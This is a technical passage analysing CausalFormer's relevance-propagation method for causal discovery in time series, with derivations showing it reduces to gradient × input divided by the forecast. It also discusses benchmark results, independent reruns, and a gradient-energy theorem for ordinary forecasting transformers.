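Letzgus and colleagues explain one prediction at a time, against a reference value that the user chooses. In *CausalFormer*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2024) instead use relevance scores to find out which of several time series cause which others. They train a transformer to forecast the series, then pass relevance backward through it with a variant of LRP, which they call regression relevance propagation (RRP). They also object to zero as a reference for regression. They introduce a threshold rather than restructuring the network around a reference value, but the threshold does not appear in their final formula.

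### The forecasting network

The network receives N series over a window of T time slots and predicts every series in every slot. It learns a separate convolution kernel, a list of T weights, for each ordered pair of series, including each series paired with itself. To predict series i in slot t, it multiplies the recent values of series j by the kernel for that pair, adds the products and divides the sum by t. The result, V_jit, summarizes j's history for predicting i in slot t. When j and i are different series, the network can use j's value in slot t, since a cause can act within one sampling interval. When it predicts a series from its own history, it shifts that history back by one slot so that it can't copy the value it is predicting.

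An attention step then combines these results across series:

$$h_{it} = \sum_j A_{ij} V_{jit}$$

The network computes the attention weights A_ij from the values of the series. The weights are positive and sum to 1 over j. Several of these steps, called attention heads, run in parallel, and the network merges their results. A feed-forward layer follows, with two linear maps and a leaky ReLU between them. A leaky ReLU shrinks negative values by a constant factor instead of setting them to zero, as an ordinary ReLU does. A linear output layer then makes the forecast.

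Training minimises the squared forecasting error plus penalties on the kernels and on a learned mask. The penalties are meant to leave only a few connections. The mask multiplies the attention scores before the softmax, the function that turns them into weights. Softmax gives even a score of zero a positive weight, so shrinking the whole mask to zero would give every series the same weight, and only the penalty on the kernels can remove a connection completely.

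RRP runs backward through the output and feed-forward layers and stops at the attention weights and the kernels, so it assigns relevance scores to these rather than to the values of the series. Kong and colleagues leave out the part of the network that computes the attention weights because, they say, it does not integrate information across the series. But a change in series j can alter the forecast by changing the attention weights, and RRP does not account for this effect.

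### From the root point to the layer rule

Kong and colleagues begin with the root point. For a classifier, this is a blank sample that lacks the key information behind the positive output. In a forecast, however, zero can be an ordinary value, such as 0°C in a temperature series.

CausalFormer states that RRP "zooms the data values larger than a positive threshold" θ, which presumably means that it shifts or rescales the data until every value is above θ. Zero would then lie outside the data's range, so a forecast of zero could again stand for missing information. On this view, the difference between the input and the root point is the part of the input that caused the forecast.

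As in deep Taylor decomposition, they look for a separate root point for each neuron j, with weights W_ij and bias b_j. They choose the root that lies on a line through the actual input x in some direction v:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + r\,v_i$$

Solving for r and inserting the result in the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i W_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} W_{i'j}} R_j$$

The direction v is a free choice. CausalFormer sets v = x, so the line passes through the origin and the formula becomes the z-rule, another name for the basic rule of LRP. For a neuron without a bias, the root on this line is the origin, so the derivation ends up with the same all-zero reference point as ordinary LRP.

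Next they add the bias to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} W_{i'j} + b_j} R_j$$

The remaining share of R_j stays with the bias. This changes the point of comparison, although Kong and colleagues present it as a refinement. For example, a made-up neuron that computes 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5 outputs 1 at (1, 1). Its root on the search line is (−1, −1), and the z-rule gives scores of 4 and −3, which sum to 1. With the bias in the denominator, the scores are 2 and −1.5, and the remaining 0.5 stays with the bias. These scores are the inputs' contributions measured from the origin, where the neuron outputs 0.5. Since the origin is not a root, the root-point argument no longer supports the rule.

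### Why they accept the loss of conservation

The inputs' scores now fall short of the total. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this violates conservation but consider it an advantage for causal discovery. In their view, a bias represents influences that the input series do not contain, and without the bias term the inputs would get credit for those influences. In their test on brain-imaging data, removing the term lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.55.

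That result suggests that the term helps on this benchmark, but the interpretation of the bias is doubtful for two reasons. First, a bias reduces the inputs' scores only if it has the same sign as the neuron's output. With a bias of −0.25, the made-up neuron outputs 0.25 at (1, 1). The inputs then get scores of 8 and −6 and the bias gets −1, so the inputs' scores grow in size, and so does their sum.

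A bias is also constant, whereas an unobserved cause usually varies. Suppose a hidden series with a mean of 5 adds its value to the target. The network can store the 5 in a bias, but the series' fluctuations around 5 remain as forecasting error. Subtracting the target's mean before training would remove the 5 from the bias, but the hidden series would still affect the target.

### The final rule, and matrix products

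The denominator is now the neuron's output, and each weight is the derivative of that output with respect to one input. Kong and colleagues therefore rewrite the rule in a form that applies to any layer with parameters:

$$R_i = \sum_j x_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{R_j}{f_j}$$

where f_j is the output of neuron j. Nothing in this formula is specific to regression. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, state the same general rule for transformers that classify images and text.

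Kong and colleagues also take their treatment of matrix products from that paper. The attention step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the data or the training, so both must receive relevance. The rule applies the formula above to each factor in turn, holding the other fixed.

Suppose attention gives series A a weight of 0.8 and series B a weight of 0.2, and their convolution results are 5 and 10. They contribute 4 and 2 to a sum of 6. If that sum has relevance 1, A's attention weight and convolution result each receive 2/3, and B's each receive 1/3. B's attention weight is a quarter of A's but receives half as much relevance, because an attention weight's relevance depends on the convolution result it multiplies as well as on its own size.

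The scores in this example add up to 2, although the relevance passed in was only 1. The appendix to *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* proves that this doubling occurs in general, because each factor receives the full amount. Chefer and colleagues correct it with a normalization that Kong and colleagues' formulas omit. The omission is harmless here because both factors always receive the same total, so the normalization would only halve every score. CausalFormer also determines arrows from the attention weights and time lags from the kernels, and never adds the two sets of scores together.

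### Starting from 1

Standard LRP starts from the model's output, but RRP starts from a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the series whose causes are in question and a 0 for every other series. Kong and colleagues do this to give every sample in a batch the same starting relevance. Otherwise a forecast of 1,000 would start with a hundred times as much relevance as a forecast of 10.

Chefer and colleagues also start from a one-hot vector, with the 1 at the class they want to explain. Kong and colleagues do not discuss the consequences of this choice for a forecast, which may be negative or close to zero.

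### What the rule computes

Kong and colleagues do not derive what their rule gives for the network as a whole, but a few lines are enough. Write f for the forecast and a_j for the output of a neuron j somewhere in the network, and suppose that j has relevance

$$R_j = \frac{a_j}{f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

This is true of the output neuron, where a_j is f, the derivative is 1 and the relevance is 1. One layer further down, the rule divides by a_j, which cancels:

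$$R_i = \sum_j x_i\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{1}{a_j}\cdot\frac{a_j}{f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = \frac{x_i}{f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The last step is the chain rule, which a linear layer fits directly. A leaky ReLU passes relevance on unchanged because its slope equals its output divided by its input on both sides of zero. The matrix-product rule has the same form as the layer rule, so the result also holds for attention weights and kernel weights, with the weight in place of x_i.

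RRP is therefore gradient × input divided by the forecast. The hidden layers' denominators cancel, as in the proof by Shrikumar and colleagues, but the last one stays because RRP starts from 1 instead of the forecast.

Economists call this ratio an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. It has no unit, so it can be compared across forecasts of different sizes. But it loses the amounts in dollars or kilojoules that made conserved scores attractive for regression.

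The final rule also omits the threshold θ. It was supposed to change the root point, but the rule contains no root point, only activations and derivatives. θ can affect the scores only if someone changes the data or the network.

However, the rule still uses zero as its reference, so an input's score can depend on the units. Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's temperature as half of today's plus 10°C. If today's temperature is 0°C, the forecast is 10°C and today's temperature has a score of zero. In kelvins, the same input is 273.15, the same forecast is 283.15, and the score is 0.48, which attributes about half of the forecast to today's temperature.

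### An example with two inputs

The function f = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ (not an example from Kong and colleagues) shows how the scores behave. It has no bias, so the scores always sum to 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Forecast f | Gradient × input | RRP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 and −1.5 | 4 and −3 |
| (1, −1) | 3.5 | 2 and 1.5 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
| (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 1 and −1.5 | −2 and 3 |
| (0.76, 1) | 0.02 | 1.52 and −1.5 | 76 and −75 |
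| (0.74, 1) | −0.02 | 1.48 and −1.5 | −74 and 75 |

In all five rows, raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to the forecast and raising x₂ by one unit subtracts 1.5, but the scores vary widely. Between the first two rows, x₁ does not change, yet its score falls from 4 to 0.57 because the forecast has grown.

The sign of a score depends on the signs of the input, the derivative and the forecast. Between the first and second rows, x₂ and its score both change sign, as also happens with gradient × input. Between the first and third rows, x₂ stays at 1 and its effect stays negative, but its score goes from −3 to 3 because the forecast becomes negative. This affects the graph because CausalFormer later discards negative scores, so it would drop x₂ at (1, 1) but keep it at (0.5, 1).

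The inputs in the last two rows differ by only 0.02, but both scores change by about 150. Averaging over many forecasts does not reliably help. If x₂ scores 0.43 in 99 forecasts and −75 in one, its average is about −0.33, so a single forecast near zero has reversed the sign. The same can happen within one window, because Kong and colleagues' one-hot vector has one entry per series, while the network forecasts every time slot. If each slot of the chosen series starts with relevance 1, the slot whose forecast is closest to zero can dominate the sum.

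How often this happens depends on how the user prepares the data. Many people standardize their series before training a network, subtracting the mean and scaling to unit variance, as Higgs and colleagues did with the Lorenz system. Zero then represents the average value, so RRP is least stable when the network forecasts a value close to the average.

### Where the threshold could enter

A threshold on the data would prevent this. Suppose we add 10 to both inputs and to the target, so that every value is well above zero, and the network learns the same relationship as before. It then computes 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 5 on the shifted values. The original input (1, 1) becomes (11, 11), the forecast becomes 10.5, and the scores are 2.10 and −1.57. The scores are 1.63 and −1.00 for the original input (1, −1), and 2.15 and −1.65 for (0.76, 1). Each input's score now has the same sign in all three cases,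 and none of the scores is very large.

The drawback of this stability is that as the shift grows, x_i/f approaches 1 and the scores approach the derivatives, 2 and −1.5. With a large enough θ, RRP would in effect compute a gradient, using more computation than necessary. If "zooms" instead meant multiplying the data by a constant, the scores would not change, and the multiplication could not lift negative values above a positive threshold.

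It is not clear whether CausalFormer shifts its data. Kong and colleagues report their settings for each dataset but give no value for θ. The README of their public code, which Ecosyste.ms' *PyTorch Implementation of CausalFormer* reproduces, lists two settings for the explanation step. Both concern the later clustering of scores, and neither is a threshold. The code could still apply a fixed value during propagation, or the researchers could have shifted the datasets beforehand.

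The answer matters for their experiments. Their synthetic series contain standard normal noise, so without a shift, forecasts close to zero are probably common.

### Repairs for small denominators

Division by small numbers is an old problem in LRP, and conservation does not prevent it. Chefer and colleagues give an example in which two huge contributions of opposite sign add up to 1. If the contributions are 1,000 and −999, the relevances are also 1,000 and −999, and the total is still conserved.

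For additions of two sets of activations, Chefer and colleagues use the same normalization as for matrix products, which keeps each set's total between zero and the incoming relevance. In this example, each set contains a single number, and the normalized scores are about 0.5 each. The normalization prevents the scores from exploding, but it also removes the information that the two contributions opposed each other.

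The epsilon rule is the most common repair. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) derives the loss for a linear layer without biases, where a neuron with weighted sum z loses a fraction ε/(|z| + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 0.1, a forecast of 3.5 loses less than 3% of its relevance, while a forecast of 0.02 loses 83%. This limits the damage from forecasts near zero. But ε is given the same sign as z, so the scores still change sign when the forecast does.

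Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, remove the division by the weighted sum altogether. Each neuron passes down its own score times the input times the weight, divided only by the number of its inputs:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_i W_{ij} R_j$$

for a fully connected layer with M inputs. The denominator is now a fixed whole number. The method also has no constant to tune, which the epsilon and gamma rules do. It still needs a division where a network adds a layer's input back to its output, because the two branches can have very different scales.

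The table applies several rules to f = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ at three of the inputs from before.

| Rule | (1, 1) | (0.76, 1) | (0.74, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRP | 4 and −3 | 76 and −75 | −74 and 75 |
| RRP with ε = 0.1 | 3.3 and −2.5 | 12.7 and −12.5 | −12.3 and 12.5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25, starting from 1 | 2.5 and −1.5 | 4.8 and −3.8 | 5.3 and −4.3 |
| Relative LRP, starting from the forecast | 0.5 and −0.38 | 0.015 and −0.015 | −0.015 and 0.015 |
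| Relative LRP, starting from 1 | 1 and −0.75 | 0.76 and −0.75 | 0.74 and −0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 2 and −1.5 | 1.52 and −1.5 | 1.48 and −1.5 |

The gamma rule behaves well in this table but can still divide by zero at other inputs. For positive inputs, its denominator is 2.5x₁ − 1.5x₂, which is zero at (0.6, 1) even though the forecast there is −0.3.

Relative LRP is stable, but its scores conserve relevance only up to a factor that varies with the input. In this example, the scores that start from the forecast sum to f²/2, so averaging them over a batch would give large forecasts a lot of weight and forecasts near zero almost none. The scores also change sign with the forecast, which is less of a concern for the image classifiers that Nyiri and Gibaru had in mind. Starting the propagation from 1 instead solves both problems here, because it gives half of gradient × input.

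In deeper networks, Relative LRP differs from gradient × input because each hidden neuron's activation enters as an extra factor. In the network used to introduce LRP, with hidden neurons P = 3 and Q = 1, the basic rule gave the two inputs relevances of 10 and −5. Relative LRP gives less weight to Q, which has the smaller activation, and the inputs receive 17.5 and −3.75, or 6.4 and −1.4 after rescaling to sum to the output of 5.

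Nyiri and Gibaru tested their method only on image classifiers. In one test, they used images of handwritten digits on a grey background and blacked out all but the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute contributions. The network still classified more than 98% of the images of each digit correctly. These results provide little evidence about how well the method works for forecasts that cross zero.

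A simpler repair for CausalFormer is to start propagation from the forecast, as standard LRP does. The last denominator then cancels, and the scores are gradient × input. Computing the gradient directly also avoids dividing by small hidden activations, and Shrikumar and colleagues note that this removes LRP's numerical instability. To keep large forecasts from dominating, one could divide all scores for a series by a fixed amount, such as the series' standard deviation, instead of by each forecast.

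In *Transforming Causality*, Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025) use large gradients instead of relevance to identify causal links and time lags in their own forecasting transformer, so they don't divide by a forecast. Gradients depend on the units of the series, but the authors scale each numerical series so that its 5th percentile becomes 0 and its 95th becomes 1.

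## How CausalFormer turns relevance scores into a causal graph

RRP gives CausalFormer a relevance score for every attention weight and every kernel weight, one target series at a time. Kong and colleagues multiply each score by the size of the matching gradient, set negative results to zero and average over the attention heads. They then cluster the scores, draw arrows to the target from the series in the top clusters, and use the kernel scores to give each arrow a time lag.

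To find the causes of series i, CausalFormer uses only row i of the attention matrix, which has one entry for each series j. This assumes that the series mix only in the attention step. The assumption is reasonable because CausalFormer has a single attention layer, except that one series can also affect another through the computation of the attention weights, a route that RRP leaves out. With a second layer, information about j could reach i through a third series k without appearing in row i.

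### Multiplying relevance by the gradient

Kong and colleagues reason that a forecast is sensitive to quantities with large gradients, so a large gradient is also a sign of a causal relation. This sounds like adding a second piece of evidence, but relevance already contains the gradient. For a forecast f and an attention weight A_ij, the result derived earlier for RRP turns the product into

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}\right| R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}\right|$$

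The size of the score therefore grows with the square of the gradient. If two series have the same attention weight but one has twice the gradient of the other, its score is four times as large.

Squaring can change the number of arrows even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose three series have equal attention weights and gradients of 10, 7 and 2. CausalFormer groups nearby scores with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that splits three scores into two clusters at the widest gap. Relevance alone would therefore put 10 and 7 together and produce two arrows. The squares are 100, 49 and 4, so the widest gap is between 100 and 49, and only one arrow remains.

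### Causes that lower their target

Attention weights are positive, so a score is negative when series j pushes the forecast towards the opposite sign. Kong and colleagues treat negative scores as non-causal and set them to zero. Granger causality doesn't justify this, because a series that lowers its target can improve the forecast as much as one that raises it.

Where zero lies in the data determines whether the step loses such causes. Take f = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ again, and let both inputs vary independently around zero with a normal distribution. The contribution −1.5x₂ has the same sign as the forecast about 70% of the time, and this would also be true if the coefficient were +1.5. Setting negative scores to zero then discards some evidence about every series, but it doesn't single out the ones that lower the target.

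If 10 is added to every series, however, the contribution of x₂ is negative in practically every window while the forecast stays positive, so x₂ gets a score of zero and no arrow. A threshold that keeps all values well above zero would make RRP's scores stable, as the previous section showed, but it would also tend to hide causes that lower their target. Data that are already positive, such as prices or gene expression levels, have the same problem unless the user centres them first.

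The published formula can be read as clipping the scores either before or after averaging them, and the order also affects the result. If a series scores 3 in one attention head and −3 in another, clipping negative scores to zero first gives an average of 1.5, while averaging first gives zero.

One of the test datasets could have settled how much the clipping costs. Lorenz 96 is a simple model of the atmosphere with its variables arranged in a ring:

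$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F - x_i + x_{i-1}\,(x_{i+1} - x_{i-2})$$

When x_{i−1} is positive, x_{i+1} raises x_i and x_{i−2} lowers it. Comparing how often CausalFormer recovers each of these two causal links would directly test the effect of clipping, but Kong and colleagues report only the overall score.

### Drawing arrows and choosing lags

For each target, CausalFormer uses k-means to group the relevance scores into n clusters and treats every series in the top m clusters as a cause. A larger m/n gives a denser graph.

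This makes each arrow depend on the other candidates for the same target. If four series score 0.50, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.02 and are split into two clusters, the first two form the top cluster and both get arrows. If a fifth series scores 5, it forms the top cluster alone, and the first two lose their arrows although their scores haven't changed. The rule also gives every target at least one arrow, possibly from itself, because there is always a top cluster. The graph therefore can't show that a series has no causes among those measured.

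CausalFormer gets the lag of an arrow from j to i from the kernel for that pair. It finds the slot with the largest score and counts back from the end of the window, so in a window of 16 slots, a peak at slot 14 means a lag of 2. Each arrow gets only one lag, even if j affects i after both one step and five. The lag is also reliable only if the network puts its weight on the right slot. If a series changes slowly, its neighbouring values are nearly interchangeable, and the network can forecast well from the wrong one.

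### F1 scores on simulated data

Kong and colleagues tested CausalFormer on four synthetic structures of three or four time series each, on Lorenz 96 with ten variables, and on 28 brain networks. They call the brain data real, but Huang and colleagues describe the same collection as simulated functional MRI (fMRI). The true graph is available because the data are simulated.

The CausalFormer paper compares its method with five other neural methods. cMLP trains a separate small network for each target. A penalty pushes the input weights of unhelpful series to zero, and the nonzero weights that remain define the graph. cLSTM is a recurrent version of cMLP. TCDF uses convolutional networks with attention scores, and DVGNN is a graph network. CUTS, which was built for irregularly sampled series, fills in missing values while it learns a sparse graph. The table gives the mean F1 and standard deviation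 for the main competitors.

| Dataset | cMLP | TCDF | CUTS | CausalFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.55 ± 0.19 | 0.68 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
| Mediator | 0.71 ± 0.14 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.23 | 0.71 ± 0.06 |
| V-structure | 0.73 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.15 | 0.77 ± 0.05 |
| Fork | 0.51 ± 0.33 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.19 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| Lorenz 96 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
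| fMRI | 0.58 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.13 | 0.66 ± 0.09 |

CausalFormer has the highest mean on every dataset, though it ties with TCDF on the diamond and with cMLP on the mediator. Most of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, but they can still be meaningful, because a standard deviation measures how much the results vary, not how uncertain the mean is. If the fMRI standard deviations are calculated across the 28 networks and the two methods' results are independent, the gap of 0.05 to CUTS has a standard error of about 0.03, which makes it only suggestive. Comparing the methods network by network would be more informative, since some networks are harder than others for every method.

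A bigger worry is how well a trivial graph would do. On Lorenz 96 each variable has four causes out of ten candidates, counting itself, as Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, set out. Drawing every possible arrow therefore gives a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. CausalFormer's 0.69 is clearly better than that. CUTS barely beats it, and TCDF does worse. (TCDF seems to be a weak competitor on this system in general: *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) names it as one of only two methods that failed on a 40-variable version with mild chaos.)

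The results on the synthetic structures look worse. A remark about the settings suggests that the true graphs include an arrow from each series to itself. If so, the fork has three such arrows and only two between different series. A method that draws only self-arrows would then have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75 on the fork. DVGNN's score there is exactly 0.75, with a standard deviation of zero. Drawing only self-arrows would also score 0.75 on the V-structure and 0.67 on the mediator and the diamond, so CausalFormer's lead over this method would be between 0.01 and 0.04. Separate scores for arrows between different series would show how well CausalFormer detects them.

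### Settings chosen with the true graph in view

Kong and colleagues tuned CausalFormer for each dataset but ran the other methods with their developers' configurations. Some of this tuning relied on knowing the true causal graph. For the V-structure and the fork, they raised the softmax temperature from 1 to 100 and cut the sparsity penalties from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰, because these graphs have few arrows between different series. For Lorenz 96, they raised m/n from 1/2 to 2/3 to suit its dense graph. For the fMRI data, they removed the penalties to encourage more arrows.

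Using the true density is common in this field and is fair enough when every method gets the same help. It may not matter much if the scores separate well. Muhammad and colleagues binarized their Mask2Cause scores once with the true density and once by clustering without it. In the worst Lorenz 96 case, clustering raised the number of wrong entries from 6 to 10 out of 100. There is no such comparison for CausalFormer, and the true density isn't available in advance for real data.

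### Lags

CausalFormer is worse than its competitors at recovering lags. The usual measure is precision of delay, which *Causal-INSIGHT* (2026) defines as the fraction of correctly drawn arrows that also have the right lag.

| Dataset | cMLP | TCDF | CausalFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mediator | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| V-structure | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Fork | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
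| Lorenz 96 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that cMLP penalises older observations more heavily, whereas CausalFormer treats all observations in the window equally. That may well account for cMLP's advantage, since favouring recent values helps when the true lags are short. An arrow from CausalFormer is therefore better evidence that two series are related than of how long one takes to affect the other.

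### What the ablation compares

The fMRI ablation removes one part of the method at a time.

| Variant | Score used for an arrow | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretation | Raw attention weight | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| No relevance | Absolute gradient | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| No gradient | Relevance | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| No bias term | Relevance without the bias term × absolute gradient | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
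| Single convolution kernel | Relevance × absolute gradient | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Full model | Relevance × absolute gradient | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Reading the graph from the raw attention weights gives the worst results, which supports the criticism that attention weights alone don't fully show what the network uses. Dropping the bias term lowers recall but barely affects precision. The relevance-only row is harder to judge because its reported standard deviations equal its means, presumably a misprint.

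The table is weaker evidence for relevance propagation itself. As the formula above shows, the first three variants and the full model all draw on the same few quantities: the attention weight, the gradient and the forecast. The table omits an obvious variant, the attention weight times the squared gradient, with no division and no backward propagation of relevance. If that variant also scored 0.66, combining the weight and gradient would be what helps, and one ordinary gradient computation would be enough. The full model may also have had an advantage if the variants kept the settings tuned for it.

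Huang and colleagues got better results from gradients alone. They trained a four-layer transformer on windows of eight past values, moved each input value slightly up and down, and averaged the change in the forecast over the training data. On every dataset, they drew an arrow only if the change was at least 15% of the largest change for that target. Their F1 was 0.80 on the fMRI data, 0.84 on Lorenz 96 and between 0.80 and 0.87 on the small structures. Between 97% and 100% of the lags were correct.

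The 0.50 for gradients in the ablation came from a different kind of gradient. Huang and colleagues measured how the forecast responds to a past value of a series. The ablation measured how the forecast responds to an attention weight, a response that depends on the current size of the series as well as on its influence. The networks, windows and thresholds also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the improvement. The comparison also isn't a replication, since the F1 scores it lists for CausalFormer are identical to the original ones.

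### Sea-surface temperatures

Kong and colleagues also applied CausalFormer to ten years of sea-surface temperatures in the North Atlantic, on a grid of 260 points. They report northward arrows along the North Atlantic Drift and the Norway Current and southward arrows around Greenland, and conclude that the graph generally matches the ocean currents.

The match is plausible, but there is no true graph to check it against, and they don't count the arrows that disagree with the currents. They also built the expected answer into the data to some extent by choosing 38-day time slots so that water moving at a typical 0.3 metres per second would travel about 1,000 kilometres per slot. The arrows could also come from weather systems that cross the same ocean, or from a seasonal cycle that peaks at different times in different places, which can let one point's past predict another's future.

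There is also very little data for a graph of this size. Each of the 260 series has 97 values, which makes 25,220 in total, but the graph has 67,600 possible arrows. Agreement between a selection of the mapped arrows and known currents is a reasonable sanity check, but it doesn't show what fraction of all the arrows is correct.

### Independent tests

Two papers from 2026 reran CausalFormer, each to compare it with a new method. Muhammad and colleagues ran the official code, using the published settings for benchmarks that had them. They report AUROC, so the clustering step does not affect their results. The figures for cMLP and TCDF come from an earlier benchmark. VAR refers to a linear system in which each series depends on a few others.

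| System | CausalFormer | cMLP | TCDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 96, F = 10, 250 steps | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Lorenz 96, F = 10, 500 steps | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Lorenz 96, F = 40, 250 steps | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Lorenz 96, F = 40, 500 steps | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| VAR, 500 steps | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| VAR, 1,000 steps | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

CausalFormer does best at F = 40, close to the range of 30 to 40 in the original experiments. It does clearly worse at F = 10, where the system is less chaotic and cMLP finds the graph more easily. CausalFormer outperformed cMLP on Lorenz 96 in the original experiments, but it doesn't here. The original test used longer series and scored finished graphs, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't support ranking CausalFormer above cMLP in general.

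The same paper includes five simulated gene networks with 100 genes each, from a benchmark called DREAM3. CausalFormer's AUROC was 0.64 on one of them, tied for the best result, but below chance on the other four, ranging from 0.26 to 0.48. These are single runs on very short series of 21 time points, and several other methods were also close to chance. An AUROC of 0.26 is still odd, because it means that real arrows mostly ranked below absent ones, and reversing the ranking would have given 0.74. Genes that lower the expression of others may contribute, because expression levels are never negative and CausalFormer would then tend to give such genes a score of zero. Muhammad and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

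In *TTCD*, Faruque, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, in which an arrow counts only if its lag is also correct. Most of their data are also non-stationary, meaning that statistical properties, such as the average, change over time, which CausalFormer doesn't account for. CausalFormer's F1 was 0.31 and 0.11 on two synthetic datasets, zero on atmospheric turbulence data, and 0.43 on Arctic sea ice data, where only their own method scored higher (0.45).

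On a simulated fMRI network with five regions, CausalFormer's F1 was again zero, although it had averaged 0.66 on this kind of data in the original experiments. Given its record with lags, it may have found some of the right pairs but assigned them the wrong lags. Faruque and colleagues say they tuned every method, but their list of settings leaves out CausalFormer, so it is hard to tell whether the score was due to wrong lags, poor settings or wrong arrows.

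## Causal graphs from an ordinary forecasting transformer

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* that an ordinary transformer can be used instead of the purpose-built network with a single attention layer that CausalFormer needs. They train a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models, to forecast the next value of every series from the recent past. Neither the network nor its training objective is designed to find causes. After training, they measure how sensitive each forecast is to each past value and draw arrows from the most influential past values. They also prove a theorem about when these sensitivities reveal the data-generating graph, whereas Kong and colleagues supported CausalFormer mainly with benchmarks.

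### The four assumptions

The theorem concerns a system in which each variable depends on some earlier values of the measured variables (its direct causes), on unobserved influences and on fresh random noise. It makes four main assumptions:

- Conditional exogeneity: given a target's observed direct causes, its unobserved influences are independent of the other observed variables.
- No instantaneous effects: every cause takes at least one time step to act.
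- Lag-window coverage: the window of past values that the network receives contains all the direct causes.
- Faithfulness: every direct cause leaves a trace in the data, so no coincidence hides one completely.

Conditional exogeneity is weaker than the common assumption that the data include every common cause. A hidden influence can affect several series at once, as long as its value at each step is independent of the past. It can also be correlated with the target's direct causes, which distorts the size of their derivatives but not which inputs have a derivative of zero. The assumption fails if the hidden influence makes another series informative about the target even once the direct causes are known, as a slowly varying hidden driver usually does.

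Instantaneous effects depend partly on the sampling rate, since a cause that acts within an hour is instantaneous in daily data.

Faithfulness can fail in odd cases. Suppose someone spins a dial by a random amount, with every amount up to a full turn equally likely. The starting position is a cause of where the dial stops, because the same spin from another start would end elsewhere. But every stopping position is equally likely whatever the start, so no amount of data on starts and stops can reveal the link. Wang and colleagues point out that such exact coincidences have probability zero in linear Gaussian models with randomly drawn coefficients. But with finite data, a near-coincidence can hide a cause just as well.

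### The theorem and its proof

Write y for the next value of one target series and x for the whole window of past values. The theorem uses the conditional density p(y | x) and asks how strongly it responds to a single past value x_j:

$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(y\mid x)\right)^2\right]$$

Wang and colleagues call this the score gradient energy. Their theorem is that x_j is a direct cause of y exactly when H_j is above zero.

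1. Given the direct causes, the other past values carry no information about the hidden influences, by conditional exogeneity. The noise is independent of the past anyway. So p(y | x) depends only on the direct causes.
2. If x_j is not a direct cause, changing it alone therefore leaves p(y | x) as it was. The derivative is zero everywhere, and so is H_j.
3. Now suppose that H_j is zero. An average of squares can be zero only if the derivative is zero almost everywhere. If x_j can vary freely while the other inputs stay fixed, a density with zero derivative in x_j does not depend on x_j at all. Then y is independent of x_j given all the other inputs.
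4. Faithfulness rules out this independence for a direct cause, so x_j is not one.

The causal part of the conclusion comes from the assumptions, and the proof does not involve a transformer. Without the assumptions, H_j > 0 means only that x_j carries information about y that the other past values lack. This is Granger causality extended from the average forecast to the whole distribution. Wang and colleagues name the econometricians Halbert White and Xun Lu as their closest predecessors. In 2010 White and Lu showed that, under conditional exogeneity, the absence of Granger causality almost always coincides with the absence of direct causation. Wang and colleagues add faithfulness to remove the exceptions, and they add a quantity that can be computed from a forecaster's derivatives.

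The formula simplifies if y equals a function f of its direct causes plus normal noise with a constant variance σ². The log density is then −(y − f)²/2σ² plus a constant, and its derivative is the noise divided by σ², times the derivative of f. Since the noise is independent of the inputs, squaring and averaging gives

$$H_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

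The expectation on the right is the gradient energy, G_j. A network trained with squared error learns an estimate of f, so its derivatives give an estimate of G_j. For f = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂, the gradient energies are 4 and 2.25 whatever the inputs. Unlike CausalFormer's scores for the same function, they don't grow when the forecast comes close to zero.

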